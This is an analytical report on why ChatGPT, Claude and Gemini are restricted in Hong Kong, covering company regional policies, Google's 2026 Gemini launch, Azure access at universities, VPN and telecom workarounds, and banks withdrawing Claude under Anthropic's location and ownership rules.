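# Hong Kong's restricted access to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

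## Why Hong Kong was left out, and why Google's position changed

The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and each publishes lists of the countries and territories where people may use its products. For years none of them offered its chatbot to the general public in Hong Kong, a Chinese city of about 7.5 million people with its own courts and currency and a largely open internet. No Hong Kong law bans the chatbots. The companies chose to leave the city out, mostly without saying why. In March 2026 Google opened Gemini to everyone there, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not done the same with their chatbots.

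Gemini is therefore the only one of the three that Hong Kong residents can officially use in December 2026. On 13 November, the trade publication Marketing-Interactive still described ChatGPT as "officially unavailable" in the city, in *ChatGPT isn't available in Hong Kong. But OpenAI is open for business*. OpenAI's own list, *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, also did not include Hong Kong in June.

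Hong Kong was absent from Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* in April 2026. In October, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules effective 12 November, which some news outlets took for a new ban. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared Anthropic's May and November lists of supported places and found them identical. Черкесова's *Anthropic усилила блокировки Claude* reported on 2 October that Anthropic did not officially provide Claude to users in Russia or Hong Kong. If both reports are correct, Hong Kong is still excluded, unless the list has been edited in the last three weeks.

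On the Chinese mainland, the state blocks these services through the filtering system known as the Great Firewall, and the companies also leave the mainland off their lists of supported locations. Lifting only one of these restrictions would not give mainland users access. In Hong Kong, only the companies restrict access, so each company can decide to lift its own restriction.

A place missing from a company's list is an unsupported region. Companies enforce their lists partly by geoblocking, which means refusing a connection or an account because of where the user appears to be. Their terms of service also contain a location rule, which bars anyone from using the service in an unsupported region. A VPN (virtual private network) can defeat geoblocking by making a connection appear to come from another place, but the user is still breaking the location rule. OpenAI warns that it may block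 or suspend the accounts of people who use its services, or offer access to them, outside the listed places. Hong Kong residents have nonetheless used VPNs since at least 2023, as well as third-party apps, which are services run by other companies that pass questions on to the models.

### Website, API and cloud

"Unavailable" can mean several things, because companies sell the same model in more than one way. Most people sign in to a chatbot's website or app and type. Developers use the API, which lets other software send requests to the model, and a program can send thousands of requests in the time a person takes to write one. Larger organisations often buy the model through a cloud provider, such as Microsoft (Azure) or Google (Vertex AI), under that provider's contract and rules.

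| Company | Website and app | Direct API | Cloud route |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed (November 2026) | Closed (list of June 2026) | Depends on Microsoft's terms for Azure |
| Anthropic | Closed (November 2026) | Closed under the same regional policy | Depends on the provider's contract |
| Google | Open since March 2026 | Closed (list of June 2026) | Google directs users in unlisted places to Vertex AI |

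OpenAI keeps separate lists of supported locations for ChatGPT and its API. About twenty territories, including Bermuda, Greenland and New Caledonia, are on the ChatGPT list but not the API list. Hong Kong is on neither, and in 2024 OpenAI moved to block API traffic from the city. OpenAI does not publish a list of unsupported locations. Any location missing from the API list is unsupported, so OpenAI does not need to announce an exclusion, and it gives no reason for one.

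Anthropic applies a single regional policy to Claude. According to Meduza, it bars anyone physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there and their employees in other countries, and companies in which owners from such a region hold a controlling stake. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) adds that Anthropic called the November text a clarification of existing policy. The policy also affects large foreign firms. In June, *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that JPMorgan had removed Claude from its approved tools for Hong Kong staff over licensing terms.

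### What the companies have said and what outsiders infer

On 12 June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all limited their AI tools in Hong Kong. According to Competition Policy International's *Hong Kong Residents Locked Out Of US Big Tech AI*, a summary of that report, none of the companies had explained the limits, and all declined to comment to the newspaper about their operations there.

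Anthropic is the partial exception. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) attributes the company's regional limits to "legal, regulatory, and security risks". It gives China as its example and does not mention Hong Kong. Applying this general explanation to Hong Kong is therefore an inference, and the city has a different legal system from mainland China.

Outsiders have mostly pointed to the national security law that Beijing imposed on Hong Kong in 2020, which punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. Charles Mok, a former Hong Kong lawmaker and a visiting scholar at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center, argued in the Wall Street Journal's report that a chatbot might give an unexpected answer that violates the law and put the company at risk.

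The argument depends on the fact that a chatbot composes a new answer to each question, whereas a search engine points to text that somebody else wrote. Nobody at the company reads the chatbot's answer before the user does. If a user asks for the best case for Hong Kong's independence and the model writes a persuasive one, the company's own product has generated text that a prosecutor might call incitement to secession. Training and filters make such answers rarer, but no company can promise that there will be none. This would explain why a firm might hold back a chatbot in a city where it runs other products without trouble. But Mok was describing a possible risk, and no company has confirmed that it was the reason.

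US policy towards China is another possible explanation, and the companies' lists give it some support. OpenAI's two lists, Anthropic's list and Google's list for developers all omit Hong Kong, along with mainland China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Syria, Cuba and North Korea. All four lists include Taiwan and Singapore. The companies therefore exclude all of the People's Republic but not the whole Chinese-speaking world, as one would expect if they treat all Chinese territory as a single political risk.

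Anthropic's statement does not support the stronger explanation that US export controls required the companies to leave Hong Kong out. Anthropic mentioned "strong export controls" as a policy it advocates, and did not say they required it to keep Claude out of any particular place. Its reference to legal and regulatory risks could cover American law, Chinese law or both, and describes a risk rather than a prohibition.

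Fear of copying and leakage is the best documented explanation, at least for Anthropic. The company argues that businesses controlled by a state like China may face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they can reach Claude through subsidiaries abroad. It says they could then build applications that end up serving the Chinese military, or improve their own models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. It is an inference that the same concern explains Hong Kong's exclusion, but a reasonable one, because a mainland company can easily set up an office in the city, and anyone using that office's connection would appear to be outside the mainland.

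The cost of compliance may be another reason, though none of the three companies has cited it. Opening a market requires legal review, decisions about sensitive topics, and local payment and customer support, and Hong Kong is a small market. OpenAI also omits Bermuda and Greenland from its API list, probably for reasons unrelated to security, which suggests that places sometimes stay off a list because nobody has done the work of adding them. Language cannot be much of the cost, however, since the companies already serve Taiwan, where people also write in traditional Chinese characters.

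OpenAI's advertising business further weakens the cost explanation. In November 2026 OpenAI appointed Aleph as its exclusive advertising reseller in 44 markets, including Hong Kong. Aleph handles local contracts, invoices, onboarding and first-line support, according to Marketing-Interactive. Hong Kong firms can now buy advertisements on ChatGPT to reach people overseas, though the chatbot remains officially unavailable in the city. OpenAI is evidently willing to do business with Hong Kong companies when this raises neither the danger Mok described nor the danger of copying.

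### Google opens Gemini

Google's restriction was apparently never total. A digest attached to Caixin Global's *Google to Open Gemini to All Users in Hong Kong* (2026) mentions earlier access through workarounds and through Google Workspace, the company's paid package of office software. Caixin labels the digest as AI-generated, so this detail may be unreliable. If it is right, Google already offered Gemini in Hong Kong before 2026 to customers with a contract and employer-managed accounts.

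On Monday 16 March 2026, Google announced that it would open the Gemini web app to all users in Hong Kong, with the mobile version to follow. Michael Yue, who runs sales and operations for Google Hong Kong, said the expansion would "drive more creativity and productivity in the city". That is a reason to offer Gemini there, but it does not explain why Google had not done so for three years or what had changed.

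Paid plans followed from April. Lawton (2026), in *Gemini Spark 登陸香港 Google 24 小時個人 AI 代理小龍蝦 首批 AI Ultra 用戶率先使用*, listed three of them at the end of July: Plus at HK$38 a month, Pro at HK$158 and Ultra from HK$799. In June, Google had cut Ultra's price from nearly HK$1,588 and its storage from 30 to 20 terabytes. Lawton read the price cut as a sign of fierce competition for AI subscribers.

Google launched Gemini Spark in Hong Kong on 29 July. Four and a half months earlier, the city had no official consumer access to Gemini. Spark is an agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user as well as answering questions. It runs on virtual machines in Google's cloud, so it keeps working after the user closes their laptop. It connects to Gmail, Google Docs and Google Slides, and Google designed it to ask for consent before riskier steps such as making a transaction or sending an email. Google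 had first shown Spark in May, and the Hong Kong release used a newer model, Gemini 3.6 Flash instead of 3.5 Flash. Ultra subscribers got it first, and Google promised it to Pro subscribers within weeks.

Developers did not get the same access. In June 2026, three months after the announcement, Hong Kong was still missing from the list of places where Google offers the direct Gemini API and AI Studio, its website for trying out models. The long list includes Antarctica and the uninhabited Heard Island and McDonald Islands. Google suggests that developers in unlisted places try the Gemini API in Vertex AI, the cloud route. Google may have changed the list since June.

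Spark's launch in Hong Kong is not evidence that Google has opened Antigravity, its framework for agents, to developers in the city. The version of Spark that Google presented in May ran on Antigravity, so Hong Kong subscribers benefit from the framework indirectly, but they receive only the finished agent.

### What the reversal implies

The national security law was in force both in 2023, when Google was restricting its chatbot in Hong Kong, and in March 2026, when Google stopped, so the law cannot have been an absolute bar to offering a chatbot there. Google also has staff in the city, including Yue, so it has more to lose from a prosecution than a company that serves Hong Kong entirely from abroad. If fear of the law alone determined whether companies offered a chatbot in Hong Kong, Google should have been among the last to offer one there.

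A weaker version of Mok's argument still holds, in which each company weighs the risk against what it stands to gain. Google may have come to trust its filters more, thought a prosecution less likely, or decided that the subscriptions were worth the risk. The earlier access through Workspace fits this reading. The same law applied to those users, but there were fewer of them and Google knew which organisations they belonged to.

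The claim that American law required the exclusion is weaker. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all subject to US export controls. If those controls forbade offering a chatbot to ordinary people in Hong Kong, Google's launch would have broken them, unless the rules had changed or Google had special permission. The controls may still limit sales to particular customers. But showing that they prevent the general public from using ChatGPT or Claude would require a specific legal text and an explanation of why Google could launch Gemini.

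US policy explains Hong Kong's exclusion better as an influence on companies' preferences than as a legal requirement. Anthropic has said publicly that AI companies should take "decisive action" to ensure that the technology serves American and allied interests, and it does not offer Claude in Hong Kong at all. Google chose differently under the same law, so a shared legal duty cannot explain the difference between the two companies, but their differing outlooks can.

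Fear of copying would explain Google's launch fairly well. Copying a model by distillation takes a very large number of its outputs, and an API is the convenient way to collect them. Someone typing into the Gemini app collects few, although scripts and multiple accounts can raise the number. Google opened the app but kept the direct API closed, at least until June. It offers much the same API on Vertex AI, but to customers with a contract and a billing account, whom it can cut off.

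Concern about copying fits the split between consumer and developer access, but Google has not given it as its reason, and companies often release consumer and developer products on different schedules for routine internal reasons. OpenAI has the same split in Bermuda, where it offers ChatGPT but not its API, and nobody suspects a distillation threat there.

The balance of cost and return is the factor most likely to have changed between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 chatbots were experiments that brought in little money and could embarrass their makers. By the spring of 2026 Google had three subscription plans, a Hong Kong office to sell them, and no official competition there from ChatGPT or Claude. This explanation is also an inference, but it requires no change in the law and explains why Google moved first. OpenAI has a similar commercial motive, and through Aleph it now has a partner that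 bills Hong Kong companies in local currency, but by mid-November it had still not opened ChatGPT to those companies' employees.

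## OpenAI's 2024 API block and the routes around it

In late June 2024 OpenAI emailed developers to tell them they had "API traffic from a region that OpenAI does not currently support", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI To Pull Plug on 'Unsupported' Nations Like China From July 9*. OpenAI said it would take additional measures to block such traffic from 9 July, and that developers would need to be in a supported region to keep using its services. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) gives the same date. Wency Chen reported in *Tech war* that the measures covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

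Hong Kong was already an unsupported region, so its formal status did not change. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) described the move as enforcement of an existing policy. Until then OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of API traffic from unsupported regions. According to Landian News' *Some Developers Have Received Warning Letters*, the API had relatively few restrictions and sometimes worked where OpenAI did not officially offer it. OpenAI planned to block this traffic from 9 July. In its emails, OpenAI did not threaten to close accounts, though its guidelines already allowed it to.

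OpenAI did not explain the timing of the block, according to ABC News' *Hong Kong is testing out its own ChatGPT-style tool*. As context, Bloomberg noted that OpenAI had disclosed in May that it had cut off at least five covert influence operations, and that Washington was pressing to limit Chinese access to advanced AI. An industry insider told Chen that the block amounted to another American restriction on China. But US law probably did not require it, because Microsoft, which is subject to the same law, kept selling OpenAI's models in Hong Kong.

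The block affected developers in Hong Kong and on the mainland, many of whom had been sending requests to the API through proxies and servers abroad. It also affected developers in other countries whose apps had users in Hong Kong. One of them wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Identifying API Keys with Traffic from Unsupported Regions*, that customer support had eventually said part of the app's traffic, probably about 5 per cent, came from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. The app ran on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs code on servers close to each visitor, so a question typed in Hong Kong could reach OpenAI from a Hong Kong server.

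This developer had several API keys for different projects and could not tell which one had caused the warning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July*. The developer advised others to accept traffic only from regions on OpenAI's list. An app maker who follows this advice shuts out all Hong Kong users, even if the app mostly serves people elsewhere and OpenAI has never dealt directly with its users in Hong Kong.

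Chinese AI companies quickly offered replacements. Zhipu, a Beijing start-up, promised 150 million free tokens (the short chunks of text used to measure a model's input and output) and training courses to developers who switched. Alibaba, Baidu, Baichuan and 01.ai offered discounts or free services, according to *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong, as OpenAI curbs API access* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Hong Kong developers could take up these offers, but those who wanted OpenAI's own models could still get them through Microsoft.

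### Buying OpenAI's models from Microsoft

To use OpenAI's models on Azure, a Hong Kong organisation signs a contract with Microsoft and pays Microsoft, so it is not OpenAI's customer. Microsoft decides whether the organisation is eligible and which models it may use. The organisation's own software, often a chat page for staff, then sends questions to a model that Microsoft runs in a data centre outside Hong Kong.

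Microsoft launched the service in Hong Kong in March 2023, letting developers apply to use GPT-3.5, ChatGPT, the programming model Codex and the image generator DALL-E 2. In September, The Star's *Microsoft sees booming enterprise AI demand in Hong Kong* (2023) reported that AI usage on Azure in the city had risen sevenfold in six months. That period began around the time of the launch, so the figure shows quick adoption but gives little indication of the size of the business.

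When OpenAI announced its block, Microsoft's Hong Kong office told the South China Morning Post that there had been "no change to our Azure OpenAI service offerings in Hong Kong" and that it would continue to serve "eligible customers" through models deployed outside the city. "As an independent company, OpenAI makes its own decisions," it added. After the block began, Microsoft repeated that the restrictions had "no impact" on it and described plans to bring its AI service to every school in the city, according to Asia Education Review's *Microsoft brings AI to Hong Kong school, expands as OpenAI recedes*.

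Yicai reported in *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China* that individual developers on the mainland would lose the service on 21 October 2024, four days after Microsoft notified them. Microsoft cited regulatory requirements and kept serving enterprises. Feng noted in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* that Azure had been the only legitimate way for those individuals to use OpenAI's models. The change did not extend to Hong Kong, but it shows that Microsoft can cut off a whole class of customers at four days' notice.

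Microsoft's Hong Kong service was still running in autumn 2026. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University added three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on 1 September and stated that they run on Azure (PolyU, 2026). The Education University of Hong Kong added the newer GPT-6 Astra to its Azure-based platform on 9 September. Microsoft's 2024 assurance has therefore held for more than two years, at least for the universities.

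Companies use the same route but publish less about it. Microsoft lists CSOP Asset Management, a Hong Kong investment firm, among its local customers for the Azure OpenAI Service. The listing is undated promotional material with no usage figures, but it shows that Microsoft has accepted local customers other than schools and universities.

### What the universities built

The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) was early to adopt its own version of ChatGPT. The HK Hub's *HKUST creates its own version of ChatGPT for students, faculty, staff* reported that the service would launch for all members of the university on 1 June 2023. It ran GPT-3.5 models on Azure, gave each user a monthly quota and capped the number of prompts per chat.

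The University of Hong Kong (HKU) temporarily barred generative AI early in 2023. According to Microsoft's *At The University of Hong Kong, a full embrace of generative AI*, the university's IT department then paid for staff to try Azure OpenAI from April to June, skipping the usual tender because nobody yet knew what the requirements should be. In August, HKU and seven other universities announced that they would open the service to staff and students. The South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to bring OpenAI to eight Hong Kong universities* names all eight, including HKUST, PolyU and EdUHK.

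HKU's general chatbot opened on 1 September 2023. In the first 20 days, at least 3,600 students (more than 10 per cent) and some 2,200 staff (about 17 per cent) used it. Microsoft describes the universities' access as having "few restrictions". But Leopold Chen reported in *University of Hong Kong allows artificial intelligence program ChatGPT for students* that HKU would allow each student a combined 20 prompts a month across ChatGPT and DALL-E. That is less than one a day, so few of the students counted in the early figures can have relied on the chatbot.

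OpenAI's block did not interrupt these services. PolyU added GPT-4o through Azure on 3 July 2024, six days before the block began. HKUST's *Azure OpenAI API Service* later included a version of GPT-4o mini dated 18 July, nine days after the block began. On 1 December, PolyU (2024) opened an API service for researchers with GPT-4o and an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. An academic in Hong Kong whose direct API requests OpenAI refused in July could use the company's models through this service in December, with approval from a supervisor or department head.

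HKUST's current API service imitates the one OpenAI withheld more closely. It works with code written for OpenAI's API, so researchers can keep the same programming tools, and it allows up to 60 requests a minute. Every student and employee gets HK$8 (about US$1) of free credit a month, which expires at the end of the month. Once the credit runs out, they pay for what they use, according to HKUST's *Pricing of AI Models*. HKUST buys OpenAI's models from Azure, Gemini from Google, and other models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers.

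HKU's *Generative AI* page, written when GPT-5.1 was among the newest models on offer, listed 500,000 tokens a month for students and unlimited requests for staff. HKU now caps staff at 900 requests a month to text models, while students get 500,000 "AI credits" and can buy more. Staff and research students can also apply for a self-funded Azure subscription.

Newer models use up these allowances much faster. At PolyU, the same text uses 25 times as many credits on GPT-5.6 Sol as on GPT-5.6 Luna, the model with the lowest credit rate in the same family. EdUHK gives each user 1.5 million credits a month and charges GPT-6 Astra at 50 times its base rate. If one credit covers one token at the base rate, as EdUHK's explanation implies, the monthly allowance is enough for about 30,000 tokens on Astra, or roughly 22,000 English words. Questions, uploaded documents, earlier turns of the conversation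 and answers all count towards that total, so a student could use it up by asking about one long report. The same allowance would cover 1.25 million tokens on Luna.

The universities therefore offer strong models but limit their use, and their platforms lack some of ChatGPT's features. HKUST describes its platform as similar to ChatGPT, and users get features such as document upload or web search when the university adds them. PolyU's September update added models from OpenAI, Google and three Chinese developers, but not Claude.

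### VPNs, Poe and a phone company

People without such an institution, or who want the ChatGPT app itself, mostly use a VPN or a third-party app. They are hard to count because a VPN hides its users' locations, but the demand is large enough to sell products. *Best VPNs for Hong Kong to Try in 2026 (Tested & Compared)* (Gray, 2026), a buying guide, opens by mentioning that ChatGPT is unavailable in the city, though such guides have a commercial interest in making VPNs seem necessary.

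Poe, run by the American company Quora, is a third-party app that offers models from several developers without requiring an OpenAI account. Some Hong Kong institutions openly direct people to it. *AI Tools For Student And Staff*, from the PolyU-affiliated college CPCE, lists Poe for both staff and students. It also lists ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid consumer plan, as accessible through the college's Student Computer Centre. EdUHK, however, advises staff not to give Poe confidential or personal information.

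OpenAI's location rule also covers those who offer access, so a third-party app shifts the problem of compliance from the user to the company running the app. A large app that sends every question through servers in the United States would be harder to detect than the Cloudflare app, whose traffic was marked as coming from Hong Kong. That may explain why such apps kept working after the block, though OpenAI may also have private agreements with some of them.

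Since late 2025 SmarTone, one of Hong Kong's mobile network operators, has sold a workaround called AI Connect, which carries traffic for selected AI websites, including ChatGPT, over a separate channel in its network. Customers do not need a VPN and must switch off any that is already running. SmarTone's *AI Connect* lists the price as HK$28 a month with a contract and HK$38 without. Google also charges HK$38 a month for its cheapest Gemini plan.

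AI Connect originally worked only on mobile phones. In August 2026, *唔使額外 VPN 設定！一招教你用 SmarTone 5G 寬頻直駁 ChatGPT + Claude* (Cho, 2026) reported that SmarTone had extended it to home 5G broadband for an extra HK$38 a month. Every device on the household's wifi could then reach ChatGPT and Claude without any change to the router's settings. SmarTone's *Special Promotions* also describes a plan for customers aged 18 to 29, from HK$98 a month, that includes AI Connect free.

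SmarTone states that OpenAI and Anthropic have not endorsed the service and are not connected with it. In June 2026, it published terms for a related offer under which AI use does not count against a customer's data allowance. These terms require customers to obey both Hong Kong law and the AI companies' terms, and list ChatGPT and Claude among the relevant trademarks (SmarTone, 2026). Using either one in Hong Kong can be legal, but it breaches the company's terms. SmarTone disclaims liability for such breaches, which leaves the risk with the customer.

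Hong Kong bans neither VPNs nor the chatbots, so breaking OpenAI's location rule is a matter between the user and OpenAI. A major phone company would be unlikely to advertise AI Connect so openly if the authorities considered it illegal. OpenAI's *I'm traveling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT* says only that customers visiting unsupported regions may have trouble logging in, and offers to help them cancel subscriptions they can no longer use. Anthropic has enforced its rules against Claude users more severely. Hong Kong law, including the national security law, still applies to what people do with a chatbot's answers, however they got them.

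### Azure compared with a VPN

An eligible Azure customer breaks neither Hong Kong law nor its supplier's terms. This may be the most important difference for a bank or university, which cannot easily tell its staff to break a contract routinely. An individual VPN user risks losing their account and whatever is stored in it.

Azure also gives an institution more control over its data. EdUHK cites Microsoft's assurance that it does not keep conversations to train future models. HKUST's *Comparison of Generative AI Tools* approves its own platforms for confidential work and warns that most public chatbots reserve the right to train on what users type. A VPN doesn't change this, because the conversation still goes to OpenAI under its consumer terms. A third-party app adds another company that can read the questions, though SmarTone says it neither reviews nor stores its customers' conversations.

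But the university may be able to read students' chats instead. EdUHK keeps them on its own server so that, for example, a course instructor can review them if necessary. It deletes conversations after they have been inactive for six months. HKU lets users choose a temporary chat that it does not save. A student who is more worried about a teacher reading their chats than about OpenAI doing so might reasonably prefer the VPN.

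Azure is more reliable from day to day because Microsoft has agreed to provide the service and has no reason to block its own customers, but new models can take longer to arrive. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, and PolyU's users got it almost eight weeks later, though PolyU may have caused some of the delay. A VPN user can try a new model the day it reaches ChatGPT, provided the connection works and OpenAI doesn't block the account. The greater risk with Azure is that a policy change could cut off everyone at once. EdUHK warns its users that its platform depends on Microsoft's technology, policies and terms, and individual developers on the mainland have already lost access to Azure's service through a policy change.

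Lacking an institution is a bigger obstacle than money. Students get some free use of OpenAI's models because their university pays Microsoft, and a large employer can do the same for its staff. At City University, each department or project must cover its own usage costs, according to CityUHK's *Microsoft Azure OpenAI*. A self-employed translator or a retired person has no institution to sign the contract, and Azure supplies a model for software developers to build on, not a ready-made chatbot. SmarTone sells such people a connection to ChatGPT itself for HK$28 to HK$38 a month, but OpenAI's terms still forbid them to use ChatGPT.

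## Anthropic's ownership rule and the loss of Claude at Hong Kong banks

In September 2025 Anthropic added an ownership rule to its older location rule, so a company can lose access to Claude because of who owns it, even if all its staff work in a supported country. In 2026 two Wall Street banks and a crypto exchange stopped their Hong Kong staff from using Claude. The banks are American, so the location rule affected them rather than the ownership rule.

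### How the ownership rule works

Anthropic's location rule did not stop a Chinese company from signing up for Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore, because Singapore is on Anthropic's list of supported places. Anthropic said companies were doing this, and on 4 September 2025 it barred organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from places where it does not allow its products, "regardless of where they operate". The ban includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

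The location of the office makes no difference because Anthropic is concerned about the legal pressure a government can put on the parent company. Anthropic argued that the personal preferences of a subsidiary's staff would not protect it. Besides military use and distillation, Anthropic was concerned that firms covered by the rule could use Claude to compete with technology companies from the United States and allied countries. An Anthropic executive acknowledged to the Financial Times that the rule would affect revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

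The rule covers every unsupported region, including Hong Kong, and Anthropic made no exception for private companies without mainland owners. The London subsidiary of a Hong Kong property group is therefore ineligible for Claude, even if it has no mainland shareholders. Press coverage focused on the mainland. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies the rule could affect.

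Three imaginary firms, each with staff in both Singapore and Hong Kong, show how the two rules differ.

| Firm | Can its Singapore staff use Claude? | Can its Hong Kong staff use Claude? |
|---|---|---|
| US bank with American owners | Yes | No, because of the location rule |
| Singapore firm, 60% held by a Hong Kong company | No, because of the ownership rule | No, because of both rules |
| Singapore firm, 40% held by a Hong Kong company | Probably | No, because of the location rule |

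The answer for the firm with a 40 per cent Hong Kong stake is only "probably" because Anthropic presents majority ownership as one case of control, not necessarily the only one. If a single Singapore family holds the other 60 per cent, the Hong Kong company clearly does not control the firm. If hundreds of small investors hold that 60 per cent, the Hong Kong company may be able to choose the board, and Anthropic could treat the firm as under Hong Kong control. The 50 per cent test counts only stakes held by companies, so it does not cover a firm in which a Hong Kong resident personally owns 60 per cent, though the broader language about control might.

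Anthropic counts indirect stakes but doesn't say how to add them up. Suppose a Hong Kong company owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a Singapore firm. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Hong Kong company 36 per cent, which is below the threshold. But the Hong Kong company controls the holding company, which controls the firm, so one could also attribute the full 60 per cent to Hong Kong. It is also unclear how the rule treats two unrelated Hong Kong companies that own 30 per cent each, since together they hold a majority but neither has control alone. A firm with owners like these would have to ask Anthropic whether the rule applies to it.

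### Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan

On 28 April 2026 the Financial Times reported that the American bank Goldman Sachs had cut off its Hong Kong bankers' access to Claude in recent weeks. A source with direct knowledge confirmed this to Reuters the next day (*Goldman cuts access to Anthropic's Claude for Hong Kong bankers, source says*). Staff had used Claude through an internal AI platform, where ChatGPT and Gemini were still available.

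Reuters could not independently establish the reason. According to the Financial Times, Goldman consulted Anthropic, strictly interpreted its contract with the company, and concluded that employees in Hong Kong should not use any Anthropic products. The decision did not extend to Goldman's contracts with OpenAI and other suppliers, according to the newspaper's account as cited in Reuters' *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI, source says*. Goldman declined to comment.

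It is unconfirmed whether Goldman staff visiting Hong Kong also lose access. Both Reuters stories describe a restriction on employees in the city and do not mention visitors. A strict reading of the location rule would cover a New York banker on a week's trip, because the rule depends on where the person is when using Claude, but Goldman's platform may not apply it that way.

JPMorgan also removed Claude for its Hong Kong staff in June because of the licence terms, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan blocks Anthropic AI access for Hong Kong staff, FT reports* (2026). The Financial Times had three sources for the removal, but Reuters could not immediately verify it, so the evidence is thinner than for Goldman. Stanciuc noted that JPMorgan's employees elsewhere could still use Claude. Stanciuc also suggested that an industry norm tends to follow when two large banks reach the same conclusion, but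 two cases are a small basis for that prediction.

The location rule affects an American bank because it applies to the people who use Claude as well as to the company that pays for it. International firms in Hong Kong had been reaching American models through internal corporate networks, on servers outside the region, according to FStech's *JP Morgan blocks Hong Kong staff from accessing Anthropic AI models* (2026). Geoblocking would not catch a question typed in Hong Kong that reached Anthropic from a server in another country, but the contract could still forbid it. One of the Financial Times' sources said the specific problem was Anthropic's explicit ban on using its models in Greater China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

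The banks' contracts are private, but Anthropic's published terms show how such a clause can work. Its consumer terms let people use Claude only if they comply with its policy on supported regions. Its terms for schools apply the same policy to the "Customer and its Users". If the banks signed similar terms, a New York bank's analyst in Hong Kong would not be an eligible user, even though the bank itself would be an eligible customer.

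Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had never officially "supported" Claude in Hong Kong, so Goldman's staff had for a time used it in a place Anthropic did not list. The bank stopped after consulting the company. The ownership rule of the previous September may have led the banks' lawyers to reread the regional terms, but this is speculation.

Reuters also reported that banks were looking harder at AI tools because of data security and cyber risks. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's de facto central bank, had contacted major banks about Mythos, an Anthropic model that worried financial regulators, and reminded them to update their risk assessments. It declined to comment on Goldman's decision. The contract explains that decision better than these concerns do. A general worry about data would also have applied to ChatGPT and Gemini, and a worry about Mythos would not have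 required removing all of Anthropic's products in just one city.

It is less clear why Goldman could keep ChatGPT and Gemini, since OpenAI and Google also leave Hong Kong off their lists for direct API access. The bank probably uses them through the cloud services Azure and Vertex AI, but Reuters did not report which contracts it relies on.

In February Goldman's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, said the bank was working with Anthropic on agents that would automate a growing range of internal functions. If those agents run on Claude, the same reading of the contract would keep Hong Kong employees from using them as well as the chatbot.

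### OKX

According to 信報's *加密貨幣交易所OKX禁駐港員工使用Claude* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper's summary of a Bloomberg report, the crypto exchange OKX had its Claude enterprise account suspended. In early August 2026, after the suspension, OKX withdrew Claude from employees based in Hong Kong or travelling through China. It has since regained the account.

OKX's statement supports much of this. The company said it had learned that some Hong Kong employees' access might not have fully complied with Anthropic's geographic policy. It said it would restrict their access where necessary and send their requests to other suitable models. Anthropic responded by citing its policy, which bars access to Claude in Hong Kong and mainland China.

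Anthropic therefore probably objected to where OKX's employees were, not to who owns the company. If the exchange had failed the ownership test, cutting off its Hong Kong staff would not have made it eligible again. A company can apparently lose its whole account, including access for staff in supported countries, because of a few employees in an unsupported location. Goldman and JPMorgan took that risk by leaving Claude on their Hong Kong menus.

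### The US export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Semafor linked the order to JPMorgan's decision, describing pressure from both the US government and Anthropic, while Reuters mentioned the order only as background. The order was probably not the main reason for the decision. It left all of Anthropic's other models available, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), whereas JPMorgan removed Claude models from its list in Hong Kong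 specifically. Goldman had also done much the same in April, before the order.

### Anthropic's case for closing accounts

A bank can lose access to Claude because its own lawyers are cautious. An individual who uses Claude through a VPN has no contract to negotiate and usually learns of the limits only when the account stops working.

Anthropic defends strict enforcement mainly by pointing to distillation. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a Chinese-language history of Claude account bans, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy subscriber could reach in a month or two, so many of these accounts might have looked like ordinary customers by volume alone. This gives Anthropic a reason to check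 other signs too, such as where a connection comes from and who is behind the account.

In mid-June Anthropic accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of distillation on a massive scale, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). At the start of July, sources told the Financial Times that several Chinese companies, including the payments firm Ant Financial, had used workarounds to access Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* lists overseas subsidiaries, cloud services such as Azure, and VPNs among the alleged methods. Anthropic said it was expanding its detection systems and shutting down accounts worldwide that violated its rules.

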